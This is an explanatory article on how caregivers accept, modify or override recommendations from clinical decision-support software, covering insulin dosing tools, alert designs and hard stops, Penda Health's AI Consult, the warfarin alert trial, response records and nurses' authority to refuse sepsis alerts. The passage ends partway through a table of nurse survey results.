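# Human override and feedback in systems that give recommendations to caregivers

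## How a recommendation, a response and a revision form a loop

A decision-support system is software that gives a person a recommendation or warning about care and leaves the decision to that person. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* reports that academic groups developed the earliest ones in the 1970s. *An overview of clinical decision support systems* (Sutton, Pincock and colleagues, 2020) dates their use in care from the 1980s. Early designers thought such software might eventually take over the clinician's decisions. *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics* describes a later, more modest aim, in which the software advises clinicians and they overrule advice they believe is inappropriate.

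Overruling the system can protect the current patient from a bad recommendation. It also leaves a record that hospital staff or developers can use to improve later recommendations.

### Caregivers and the advice they receive

The caregivers who get this advice may be professionals or family members. A doctor who orders penicillin sees a warning that the patient's record lists an allergy to it. A ward nurse gets an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. In an emergency department, the software may propose a triage level, or how urgently someone needs to be seen, and on a diabetes ward it may propose an insulin dose.

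Other systems serve people who work in homes and villages. *Making Co-Design More Responsible*, by Lukkien, Ipakchian Askari and colleagues, describes a project that was building a dashboard for professionals who care for people with dementia, including home-care nurses, case managers and social workers. The project had partners in the Netherlands, Italy, Taiwan and Denmark. The dashboard combines data on sleep, eating, movement, mood and medication, and its developers explored using the data to predict emergencies and recommend ways to care for the person. In India, community health workers known as ASHAs have asked a health chatbot questions.

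Three kinds of software produce such advice. Rule-based alerts apply conditions that experts wrote in advance, such as "warn if the record lists an allergy to this drug". Trained risk models estimate the chance of an event, such as sepsis, from patterns in past patients' data. Language models write text in reply to a question or a set of notes, so a caregiver can ask a follow-up question or edit a draft. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* reports that most systems are still rule-based. One product can combine several kinds. The dementia dashboard, for example, uses both fixed rules and machine learning.

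### Five steps, from a finger-prick to a new screen

In a hypothetical case, a 76-year-old man with type 2 diabetes is in hospital with pneumonia, and his supper is on its way.

1. Data come in. A nurse pricks his finger, and the meter sends the reading to the hospital's computers.
2. The system recommends. From this reading, his earlier ones, and his age, weight and kidney function, the software calculates eight units of fast-acting insulin with the meal.
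3. The nurse responds. She can accept the dose, modify it or refuse it. She saw him leave most of his lunch, and he has just told her he feels sick. Insulin lowers blood glucose whether or not food arrives to raise it, so eight units could take him dangerously low. She gives five.
4. The software records the response: eight units recommended, five given, by whom and when, with the reason "poor appetite".
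5. Someone revises the system. Two months later a pharmacist who reads these records notices that nurses on several wards cut the supper dose for patients who are not eating. The hospital adds a question about the expected meal to the screen.

The nurse's decision was an override, which is any decision to refuse a recommendation or do something different instead. It was also a modification, an override that keeps part of the recommendation, because she kept the drug but lowered the dose. The override rate is the share of recommendations shown to caregivers that they override.

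Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues (2026) report a closely similar case from Austria in *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart*. They followed 30 patients on a ward in Graz, where nurses measured blood glucose four times a day and a rule-based program called GlucoTab suggested an insulin dose after each measurement. A doctor confirmed the total daily dose once a day, and both doctors and nurses could overrule the program at any time. The nurses accepted 99.5% of the suggestions for long-acting insulin and about 85% of those for mealtime insulin. When staff changed a mealtime dose, they usually reduced it, and the median of 67 corrections was a cut of two units. Staff may have changed mealtime doses more often because things like appetite matter far more for those doses, but the trial did not establish their reasons. The study was small, took place on a specialist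 diabetes ward and had no comparison group, and two of its seven authors work for the company that makes GlucoTab.

The same program has also been used in private homes. In *Effects of a Digital Decision Support System on Diabetes Management*, Lichtenegger, Scholle-Winkler and colleagues (2026) gave it to Austrian Red Cross nurses visiting nine older patients. The nurses entered readings on a tablet and remained responsible for the final dose, while the software logged every recommendation and what the nurse did about it. The nurses followed more than 94% of the recommendations.

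What anyone can learn at the fifth step depends on what the fourth step recorded. *Decision support interventions* (2024), a guide to the US government's certification criteria for health-record software, set a minimum for tools that draw on published evidence. Users had to be able to give feedback, and the software had to export the recommendation, the action taken, any feedback, the user, the date and the location. These requirements may no longer be current, because the government has since finalized a rule that streamlines the certification programme, as Landi reported in October in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (2026). *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller record that includes the patient's condition, the recommendation, the response (accept, modify or reject), the clinician's action and identity, the clinic's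 payment arrangement and, at a set interval afterwards, the patient's outcome. Without the outcome, the pharmacist in the invented case can see that nurses gave five units but cannot tell whether five was a better dose than eight.

### A fast loop and a slow loop

These steps form two loops, one much faster than the other. The fast loop takes hours and protects the current patient. It runs from the reading to the recommendation, to the nurse's decision, and then to a new reading. At bedtime the nurse pricks the man's finger again, and if five units were too few, the next dose can make up for it. This loop works even if nobody ever looks at the record.

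The slow loop, which runs through the record and the revision, takes weeks at best and changes what the caregivers of later patients see. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one institution where a panel of more than thirty physicians, nurses, pharmacists and technical staff meets bimonthly to review alerts. The panel looks at the alerts that staff override most and asks why each was needed and why people dismissed it. One of these alerts, an inpatient nursing alert about suicidal thoughts, had fired 141,431 times in six months, and staff took no action on it in 98% of cases. The general idea predates the current wave of AI. *The HALO Model* traces it to the "learning health system", in which data from care produce knowledge, the knowledge changes practice, and the changed practice produces new data.

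A revision can change the caregiver's authority as well as the advice. *Nurse-led implementation of an insulin-infusion protocol in a general intensive care unit* describes a unit where some patients' glucose fell too low after written instructions for insulin infusions were introduced. The unit then encouraged nurses to measure glucose more often and to compare the instructions with their own assessment. This changed the instructions from "binding" to "guiding" and gave nurses more room to use their own judgement in responding to each recommendation.

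The fast loop only requires the nurse to be right about one man, but in the slow loop, whoever revises the system must also understand why she overrode the recommendation. A log that records only "rejected" doesn't give the reason. Singh and colleagues give the example of a clinician who declines to start a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor may decline because the patient's potassium is too high, which is a reason to change the recommendation. A nurse practitioner may decline because he has never started anyone on the drug, which is a reason to train or support him and leave the recommendation alone.

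When the fast loop works, it can also make the evidence for the slow loop less reliable. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, point out that when an alert leads staff to treat a patient in time, the predicted harm does not happen, so the model looks less accurate than it is. Hospitals can avoid this problem before launch by running the system in shadow mode, recording its output without showing it to caregivers. Because the predictions do not affect care, staff can compare them with what happens to patients. However, shadow mode cannot show how caregivers will respond to the predictions or when they will override them.

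Some systems act first and have a person review the action afterwards. Poursoltan and colleagues call this "human-on-the-loop", as opposed to "human-in-the-loop", where a person decides before anything happens. The nurse with the insulin dose is in the loop. If a pump had delivered the eight units and she had read about it an hour later, she could only have treated the consequences.

### Following wrong advice and refusing right advice

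A caregiver can err by following a wrong recommendation or by refusing a correct one. Researchers call the first error over-reliance and the second under-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) quotes a definition of the ideal between them as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. Over-reliance often comes from automation bias, a tendency to follow a system's advice over other evidence. Under-reliance can come from alert fatigue, a decline in attention after too many useless alerts.

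Either error is harder to observe than to define. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts decisions by what the person thought before seeing the advice. If her first view was right and the advice wrong, she either keeps her view or wrongly accepts the advice. If her first view was wrong and the advice right, she either accepts the advice or wrongly keeps her view. But when her first view and the advice agree, her decision doesn't show whether she relied on the advice, because she would have done the same without the software. Hospital logs rarely record a first view, so many of the acceptances in them are uninformative in this way.

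The two errors trade off against each other. If the nurse starts refusing any dose that looks at all high, she will catch more wrong doses but also refuse more right ones. If she trusts the software more, she will refuse fewer right doses but miss more wrong ones. She can reduce both errors only by getting better at telling right doses from wrong ones.

In an experiment reported in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI's advice was correct in 75% of trials, and participants overrode it in 30.5%.

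| | Participant followed the advice | Participant overrode the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right (75% of trials) | 54.2% | 20.8% |
| Advice wrong (25% of trials) | 15.3% | 9.7% |

The good outcomes were the 54.2% of cases in which participants followed right advice and the 9.7% in which they overrode wrong advice, for a total of 63.9%. Following every piece of advice would have scored 75%. Participants did show some discernment, since they overrode 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the right advice, and overriding the same overall share, 30.5%, at random would have scored about 60%. They still scored below 75% because, in total, they overrode more pieces of right advice than wrong advice.

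The researchers also tested four versions of the interface. With the overall advice alone, 61.8% of decisions were appropriate, compared with 66.9% when the interface added explanations and separate advice for each type of input. The analysis found that people were following the AI more often but were no better at spotting its mistakes. When an AI is right three times in four, following it more often is enough to raise the score, but it also means accepting more of the wrong advice.

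Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025) argues that for an ASHA, acting on a wrong answer from the chatbot is worse than rejecting a correct one. She may give the wrong dose if she acts on a wrong answer, whereas if she rejects a correct one, she can still rely on her training, supervisors and peers, and the patient gets the care that was available before. The argument is sound as long as that fallback is decent. It is weaker for an allergy warning or a sepsis alert, where the software may have caught something that nobody else had noticed, and rejecting it means continuing with the mistake. A clinician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, accepted this reasoning as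 someone who receives such alerts: "For things that are more serious, having false positives is tolerable."

### What the caregiver has to contribute

The loop depends on the caregiver having information that the system lacks or being able to check the system's reasoning, because otherwise her overrides are guesses.

The more common justification for an override is that the software lacked relevant information. Singh and colleagues call this a "context" override and give the example of a patient who tells the clinician that he has not been taking his pills, which his chart does not show. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* notes that radiologists who use an AI system for prostate scans can likewise confirm, modify or reject its assessment based on patient information the algorithm does not receive. In interviews for *Challenges of maintaining research protocol fidelity in a clinical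 care setting*, staff in an insulin trial said they regularly departed from the doses recommended by a computerized calculator. One physician said the doses were for ideal patients, "and not every patient is ideal". Some of the staff also doubted the glucose readings used in the calculation.

US law includes the checking half of the condition. Decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device only if it meets four criteria. According to the law firm Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), one criterion is that the software is meant to let a health professional "independently review the basis for the recommendations", so that she does not rely primarily on them. A nurse can do this for a rule about an allergy by opening the record, but it is much harder for a risk score that a model has computed from hundreds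 of measurements.

A caregiver's reason for overriding a recommendation may not be a good one. *Software-guided versus nurse-directed blood glucose control in critically ill patients*, the report of the LOGIC-2 trial of insulin software in intensive care, counted 147 major overrules of the software's advice and classed 14 of them, fewer than one in ten, as justified. If overriding good advice does as much harm as following bad advice, and every override of bad advice corrects the error, then overriding is better than always following the advice only when more than half of the overrides are correct. The LOGIC-2 overrules fell far short of that, although they were rare, at 0.7% of glucose measurements. The two errors may also differ in harm, since preventing one dangerous low in blood glucose may be worth several needless changes of dose. Two of the 14 justified overrules were made to prevent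 a low.

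## How systems let a person accept, change or refuse a recommendation

Designers decide how much effort it takes to go against a recommendation. The least forceful software displays advice that a caregiver can ignore without a click, while the most forceful blocks her order until she changes it or gets permission. Stronger barriers make caregivers less likely to miss correct advice, but they also make it harder to refuse a recommendation that is wrong.

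| Design | What the caregiver must do | What the software can record | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive display | Nothing | What was on the screen, but not whether she read it | She never looks at it |
| Optional notice | Nothing, though she can open it | Whether she opened it | She gets used to leaving it closed |
| Pop-up to acknowledge | Click to close it | The click and its time | She clicks without reading |
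| Required reason | Give a reason or change the order | The reason she chose or typed | She picks whatever is quickest |
| Second person's approval | Wait for a colleague to agree | Both people's decisions | The colleague is absent, slow or approves by habit |
| Hard stop | Change the order or get outside permission | The new order or the permission | A patient who needs the blocked treatment gets it late |

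Authors use the term "hard stop" for different levels of restriction. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, call their kidney-disease alert a hard stop, although doctors could get past it by choosing "remind me next visit". *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* also uses the term for any alert that requires a response. In *Clinical Decision Support System Used in Spinal Disorders*, a hard stop blocks the order and a soft stop requires a reason. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* counts blocks that a doctor can lift by calling a pharmacist or specialist as hard stops. Closing a pop-up is very different from getting permission, so the term is more useful if it covers only alerts that the caregiver cannot pass without changing the order or getting outside permission.

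### Displays, notices and pop-ups

A passive display does not interrupt the user. *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* describes software that used one for several of its medication checks, showing doctors the warnings only when they pressed a button. Most of the warnings were correct as general statements, but many did not matter for the particular patient, so doctors who pressed the button still had to sort through them.

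Doctors mostly go ahead with a prescription when the system only shows them a reminder. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule-based system at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. In 2024 the system attached a simple reminder to 52,146 prescriptions, and only 517 (1%) did not go ahead. Going ahead may have been reasonable, since the hospital had downgraded some less risky problems to reminders, such as a mismatch between the drug and the diagnosis.

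A pop-up puts the advice in front of the caregiver but may not let them act on it there. One clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* complained of pop-ups that make the user confirm a problem and then go back to an earlier screen to correct it. The same clinician said the best ones "bring up the order for you".

Doctors can accept ready-made orders without meaning to. The alert that Samal and colleagues studied came with a blood-pressure drug and a blood test already ticked, and in four cases doctors seem to have ordered the drug by mistake. One patient wrote to ask about a drug on their medication list that they had never taken. The doctor replied that it looked like a misunderstanding and removed the drug from the list.

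### AI Consult

AI Consult, a language-model assistant, combines a passive display, an optional notice and a pop-up. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, developed it. Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year supervised internship. Most of the paper's authors work for Penda or for OpenAI, which made the language model and paid for the study.

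The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only on request. A clinician clicked a button in the patient's record, chose what she wanted checked and read the model's comments. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 cases, rated 64 of the outputs five out of five and found none unsafe. But clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and in many cases did not act on correct, practical advice.

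The second version, introduced in January 2025, runs in the background. Five fields in the record can trigger it: the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis and the medications. When the clinician finishes typing in one of these fields and moves on, the software sends the notes entered so far to the model, GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

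- Green means no concerns and appears as a tick.
- Yellow means moderate concerns and appears as a ringing bell, which the clinician can open or ignore.
- Red means a safety-critical problem and appears as a pop-up, which she must view and acknowledge before continuing.

After a red pop-up, the clinician can keep her decision without giving a reason. If she changes it, the software checks again. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the example of a patient diagnosed with tonsillitis whose blood test also showed anaemia. The model flagged that anaemia was missing from the diagnosis, and the clinician added it.

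Penda had first tried running the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient, and it was awkward to take it back. Running the check each time the clinician left a field gave earlier advice, but testing showed that it could cause a loop of red pop-ups. If a pop-up about an earlier field appeared while she was typing her notes, her click to acknowledge it counted as leaving the notes. The software then checked the half-written notes, which could produce another red pop-up. Engineers ended the loop by excluding these clicks from the triggers.

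Penda set the thresholds between colours in the prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with the patient's notes. The prompt describes Penda's clinics, summarizes clinical guidelines, defines each category and gives examples of red, yellow and green responses. Staff moved a threshold by rewriting the explanations or examples. They added examples to make missing vital signs red, because clinicians need vital signs to choose tests and reach a diagnosis. In early tests the model also returned red for gaps in the patient's history. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have required clinicians to change their note-taking too much, so Penda made this threshold more lenient. After launch, Penda made further changes in response to clinicians' feedback. For example, the tool had been flagging missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda does not routinely take.

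Setting thresholds with examples is quick and doesn't require retraining the model, but it is less exact than using a numerical cut-off because nobody can be sure how a new example will affect cases that don't resemble it.

Penda also changed the display. The first design had only red pop-ups, which didn't suit less serious problems, so Penda added the yellow bell. It added the green tick because clinicians had been waiting in case a warning was still coming. Once the tool was in daily use, many simultaneous requests slowed it so much that its advice arrived too late. Penda rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. The advice still came too late for clinicians who wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicines, so Penda coached them to write during the visit.

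Penda then gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians and ran it in shadow mode for the others, so it could compare how often visits in each group ended with a red output unresolved (the "left in red" rate). Brigham and Women's Hospital uses a similar silent mode to test new alerts for a few weeks before anyone sees them. At Penda, independent doctors who rated a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. Penda also coached the clinicians in that group, so these figures don't show how much the design of the screen contributed. Penda has since begun another randomized trial to measure effects on patients.

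### Requiring a reason or a second opinion

AI Consult never requires a reason for an override. The system in Shanghai required one at its middle warning level, where a doctor had to either revise the prescription or write down the reason for not revising it. Of the 68,341 prescriptions that received this kind of warning, 54.2% did not go ahead, compared with 1% of those that received a reminder.

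That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of requiring a reason, because the warnings mostly dealt with other kinds of problem, such as wrong doses and quantities. One mistake accounted for 37% of the prescriptions the system stopped. The ordering screen filled in the adult dose of a steroid nasal spray, and doctors left it at two sprays per nostril for children aged 3 to 11, who should get one spray per nostril. A different default for children would probably have prevented most of these errors without an alert.

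Many caregivers override a recommendation even when they have no good reason to. *A maximum surgical blood ordering schedule* describes an alert for doctors who order a blood-group and antibody test before an operation that does not call for one. The alert fired 6,240 times in its first three months. Doctors continued for an acceptable reason, such as anaemia, in 37% of cases and cancelled the order in 11%. In the remaining half, they apparently went ahead without an acceptable reason.

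Hospitals can also require extra work to override a recommendation. *Physicians' responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes Hokkaido University Hospital in Japan, where doctors need a password to override an interaction alert. People may then accept advice to avoid the extra work, even when the advice is wrong. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025) simulated psychologists who could confirm, override or defer an AI's diagnosis. Adding a confirmation step raised acceptance by 23%, but no people took part. The simulation turned some of the less likely overrides into confirmations, so the result largely reflects the assumption that extra steps discourage overriding.

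Approval by a second person adds someone who may know more, but that person has to be available. In Shanghai, when a pharmacist was online, the system sent them the doctor's written reason, and they had 30 seconds to object before the prescription went ahead. That is hardly enough time to look into a patient's history, though it may be enough to spot a wrong dose. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the 123,914 prescriptions that the system flagged, and time ran out in 295 of those reviews. They disapproved of 220 prescriptions, but doctors rejected their view in 60 of these cases, which the system allowed if the doctor gave a reason.

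Pharmacists can instead check overrides afterwards, so nobody has to wait. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* describes a large teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed, and prescribers accepted 79.2% of those recommendations. But a patient may already have taken the drug by the time the pharmacist checks.

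### The warfarin trial

Some of the best evidence on forceful alerts comes from a randomized trial that Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania published in 2010. The trial tested an alert about prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. Penn Medicine, the university's medical organization, quotes Strom as calling this one of the very few drug interactions known to matter, so it was a favourable case for a forceful alert.

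The researchers randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals to two groups. In the control group, a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination, which was the hospitals' usual practice. In the other group, a pop-up blocked the order. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, clinicians could override the block by recording that the antibiotic was meant to prevent *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that mainly affects people with weak immune systems, or by phoning the pharmacist. Because clinicians could override it, the researchers called it a "nearly hard stop".

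The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the near-hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the university's ethics board ended the trial after six months because four patients in the near-hard-stop group had received treatment late, two who needed the antibiotic and two who needed warfarin. The researchers described the delays as clinically important, although Penn Medicine reports that none of the four was harmed. The board had at first hesitated to approve the trial because it thought the alert was so obviously better that using a control group would be unethical.

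If a clinician gave up on a drug her patient needed, the trial still counted that as a desired response. There were four delays in 194 alerts, or about one in fifty, but they cannot be weighed against the benefit because the trial measured orders and not how many bleeds the alert prevented. Clinicians could get an order through quickly for one reason the designers had foreseen, but had to make a phone call for any other good reason. A hard stop needs a fast way through for urgent cases, including those its designers did not foresee.

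Reports of such harm are uncommon. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* reviews 69 studies, almost all of which found that alerts improved prescribing. Apart from the warfarin trial, the review notes one study in which surgical infections rose after a hospital introduced an alert to shorten antibiotic treatment around heart surgery. However, a study that counts only changed orders can easily miss harm from delay.

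### Matching force to severity

Clinicians interviewed at Brigham and Women's wanted alerts to interrupt them in proportion to the danger. They found a hard stop acceptable for something critical, but wanted less disruptive designs for the rest.

Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009), in *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates*, compared two US academic medical centres that used the same service to check for drug interactions. One ranked its alerts by severity and used hard stops for the most severe, while the other displayed all alerts the same way. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers complied with 29% at the first centre and 10% at the second. For the most severe alerts, the figures were 100% and 34%, but a hard stop more or less guarantees the 100%. The moderately severe alerts are a better test, and compliance with those was also 29% and 10%. Prescribers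 may pay more attention when the display shows which alerts are serious. But the two centres could have differed in other ways, because the study used past records and was not a randomized trial.

The more recent figures from Shanghai follow the same pattern. At the top alert level, where doctors had to revise the prescription, 96.9% of 3,427 flagged prescriptions did not go ahead. But Tang and colleagues had no independent check of whether the alerts were right, so the system may have stopped some good prescriptions.

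Ranking alerts by severity helps only if the serious alerts are usually correct. At the teaching hospital where prescribers overrode 88.2% of "very severe" alerts, the rules checked for overlapping drugs over too long a period and left out relevant facts about the patient, such as ECG results. One combination of blood thinners caused almost half of the alerts. A hard stop is a poor choice for an interaction that is dangerous but rarely applies to the patient being treated.

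Hospitals may also lack the staff to do the ranking. At Brigham and Women's, most alerts came as a bundle from outside vendors, with no severity ranking. According to the interview study, customizing them takes too many resources to be practical for most hospitals.

### What a response record should hold

A good record holds the patient's state, the recommendation, the response, the action taken instead, the reason and the later outcome. For the nurse who gave five units of insulin instead of eight, the patient's state would include the lunch he had left uneaten, and the outcome would start with his glucose at bedtime. The record should also identify the software version, because changing a rule or prompt can alter the advice for an identical patient.

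Ordinary hospital software can lose several of these items. Smith, Lanham and colleagues (2024), in *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, tested alerts about the doses of two blood thinners at Michigan Medicine. When a prescriber changed an order because of an alert, the health record did not keep the original order, so the researchers had to start capturing it when the alert fired. Patient data were also sometimes incomplete. Prescribers had typed instructions such as "take a half-tablet twice daily" as free text, which the alert's rules could not read. Such gaps caused false alerts in 16 of 243 cases.

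Caregivers also respond outside the alert. In the Michigan study, 83 alerts led to a changed prescription. In 30 of those cases the prescriber simply cancelled the order, and in 24 of the 30 they placed a new one elsewhere within a week. A log of clicks inside the alert would have missed more than a third of the changes. In one case the prescriber cancelled the order and told the patient to stop the blood thinner for a while because of a COVID-19 drug. This was appropriate, but a log would show only a cancelled order and no replacement.

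An acceptance can also be misleading. When doctors accepted the advice in Samal and colleagues' alert, the software put the suggested orders in a basket for them to sign, but they signed only about a third of the orders. Yet doctors who saw the alert placed orders matching its advice more often than doctors who did not (49.9% versus 34.6%). Some evidently took the advice and ordered the treatment elsewhere.

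The outcome is often the hardest item to get, and it shows only the effect of the option that was chosen. A normal glucose reading at bedtime would show that five units was a safe dose that evening, but not what eight units would have done. Recording the caregiver's own judgement before the advice appears would show whether the software changed her mind.

### When a reason is worth the trouble

Interruptions take less time than the complaints about them suggest. The Brigham interview study cites figures from a large academic health system where pop-ups for inpatients appeared 53,106 times a month and took up about 71 hours of staff time. That is just under five seconds per pop-up, and less than half of one full-time job. Giving a reason takes longer than closing a pop-up, but even three times as long would be worthwhile if the answers were useful.

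Bad timing and repetition make alerts more of a burden. The kidney alert appeared as soon as the doctor opened the patient's chart, and one doctor typed, "Never met him yet. This field is too early". A clinician at Brigham and Women's described patients whose records list itching from opioids as an allergy. Every time someone orders an opioid, the alert returns and the clinician has to explain again that it isn't a real allergy. Clinicians have little reason to answer carefully when their answers don't stop the alert from returning.

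The reasons doctors give for overriding an alert vary in value. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) examined 6,551 overrides at a Saudi hospital. The most common reason, at 33%, was that the doctor would monitor the patient as recommended, but the log of reasons can't be used to confirm that the monitoring took place. The next, at 27.1%, was that the doctor would adjust the dose as recommended. The software counted this as an override, although it is closer to following the advice than to refusing it.

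The reasons doctors gave in Samal and colleagues' study were more useful. In 650 of 742 overrides, the doctor planned to repeat the blood-pressure reading, review the chart or talk to the patient. Few had rejected the advice outright, which suggests that the alert came too early in the visit. One doctor typed only "x", but other comments pointed to particular faults. One patient had previously had a dangerous reaction to the suggested drug, and another, according to the doctor, did not have kidney disease. But doctors could avoid giving a reason by asking for a reminder at the next visit. They did this 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they put the alert off again.

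Penda found many faults in its system through surveys, group discussions and visits to watch clinicians at work, without requiring clinicians to give reasons. The visits revealed the slow responses that testing had missed. These methods cannot explain why a clinician left a particular red warning unresolved. When an order is rare and dangerous, someone should review every override, and it is worth asking for a reason each time. A hospital will probably learn more about a frequent, low-risk alert from watching people work for a few days than from thousands of hurried answers.

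## Who may override, at work and in law

A nurse may be able to close an alert with one click but still need a doctor's permission to depart from the treatment that goes with it. The software determines how she can respond on the screen, but what she can do for the patient depends on her licence, her hospital's policies and the colleagues on duty. A hospital can therefore formally leave the final decision to its staff while a nurse on a busy shift finds that she cannot make it. Most accounts of this problem come from nurses active in unions, and the hospitals and companies involved dispute some of these accounts.

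### From an alert to an order

Adam Hart has been a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for 14 years. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case from a few years ago, when he was helping in the emergency department. An elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's AI system flagged possible sepsis. The charge nurse, who runs the shift, told Hart to take the woman to a room immediately, measure her vital signs and start intravenous fluids.

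When Hart examined her, he saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. Dialysis patients' kidneys remove too little water, so a large volume of fluid can build up in their lungs. Hart warned the charge nurse, but she told him to give the fluids anyway because of the alert. He refused. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

The software had only flagged that the woman might have sepsis. The hospital's protocol attached to that flag a treatment that usually helps people with sepsis, and the charge nurse turned the treatment into a plain instruction to give her fluids. Some of the uncertainty disappeared at each step. To override the software, Hart had to disobey a senior colleague, and an override button would not have made that easier.

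This account comes from Hart. The hospital declined to comment on a specific case, but a spokesperson said that AI "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its care teams. The outcome doesn't prove Hart was right, because nobody knows what the fluids would have done. Low blood pressure is also a common reason to give fluids, so the charge nurse might have given the same instruction without an alert. Still, Hart needed luck and confidence to get his objection heard. He was experienced enough to argue, and a doctor happened to be within earshot.

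### Needing a doctor's approval

*Nurses vs. AI*, a Becker's Hospital Review summary of a report in The Wall Street Journal, describes a sepsis alert that Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, followed despite believing it was wrong. She was sure the algorithm had not accounted for her patient's leukaemia. But she said that hospital rules required nurses to follow the sepsis protocol, that she needed a doctor's approval to override it, and that she could face discipline if she turned out to be wrong. "I can't know why. I just have to do it," she said of such alerts. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs, and the test was negative.

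UC Davis described its rules differently. It said it recommends protocols such as the blood test but does not require them, and that a nurse who thinks a protocol makes no sense for her patient should use her judgement and contact the doctor. It also said nurses don't face discipline for overriding an algorithm unless they do something "blatantly against standards of care".

Both versions involve a call to the doctor, but they differ on whether the nurse needs the doctor's agreement and on what happens to her if she is wrong. The exception for blatant violations may seem narrow to a manager, but a nurse about to ignore a sepsis alert could easily think it applies to her. Even if Beebe misunderstood the policy, she acted on the rule she believed was in force, so a hospital that wants nurses to use their discretion has to make sure they know they have it.

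The alert may still have been reasonable even though the test was negative. A hospital that tests everyone who might have sepsis will get many negative results, and an infection can be especially dangerous for someone with leukaemia. The hospital has a better case for insisting on a blood test than on fluids for a dialysis patient, because an unnecessary blood test usually does much less harm.

Some policies let a nurse disagree with an alert but not ignore it. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every one, which took nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser replied that decisions remain with its care teams and that it rigorously tests and continuously monitors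 its systems. If Mitchell's estimate is correct, half the alerts were real, so requiring staff to check the patient is fairly easy to defend, though requiring them to treat the patient would not be.

A nurse's judgement can also be weaker than the model's. In the interview *Brad Goettl wants bedside nurses to help decide how hospitals use AI* (Hagland, 2026), Goettl, chief nursing officer of the American Nurses Enterprise, described a patient whose heart rate rises over six hours from 87 to 92, then 107, then 125. A model can connect that rise with a borderline fever, a note that the patient vomited once and an old wound infection that the patient forgot to mention. A nurse who has just started her shift may know none of this. Goettl was enthusiastic about sepsis models for this reason, though he worried that companies develop clinical tools without nurses' input.

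Nurses can sometimes object as a group before a tool arrives. In 2023 UC Davis tried the BioButton, a sensor on the patient's chest that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Beebe, who represents the California Nurses Association at the hospital, used the union's contract to request a formal discussion beforehand. Nurses wanted to know how well the device worked on different body types and how quickly they had to respond to its alerts. Beebe says managers had few clear answers. They told nurses the device could help detect brain bleeds early, but she objected that slurred speech and difficulty waking appear before changes in the vital signs it measured.

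UC Davis stopped using the BioButton after about a year. Beebe says nurses noticed problems in the sickest patients much faster than the device did. The hospital similarly says the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors. Dropping the device spared nurses from refusing its vague alerts one at a time.

### What nurses report in surveys

The cases of Hart and Beebe can't show how often nurses lack the authority to refuse, but National Nurses United, the largest US nurses' union, asked 1,042 registered nurses about it. According to Becker's Hospital Review, 24% of them said AI had prompted them to make choices about patient care and staffing that they believed "were not in the best interest of patients". The union then asked these roughly 250 nurses whether they could override the algorithm.

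| Could the nurse override it? | Share of the group | Approximate number of nurses |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 17% | 43 |
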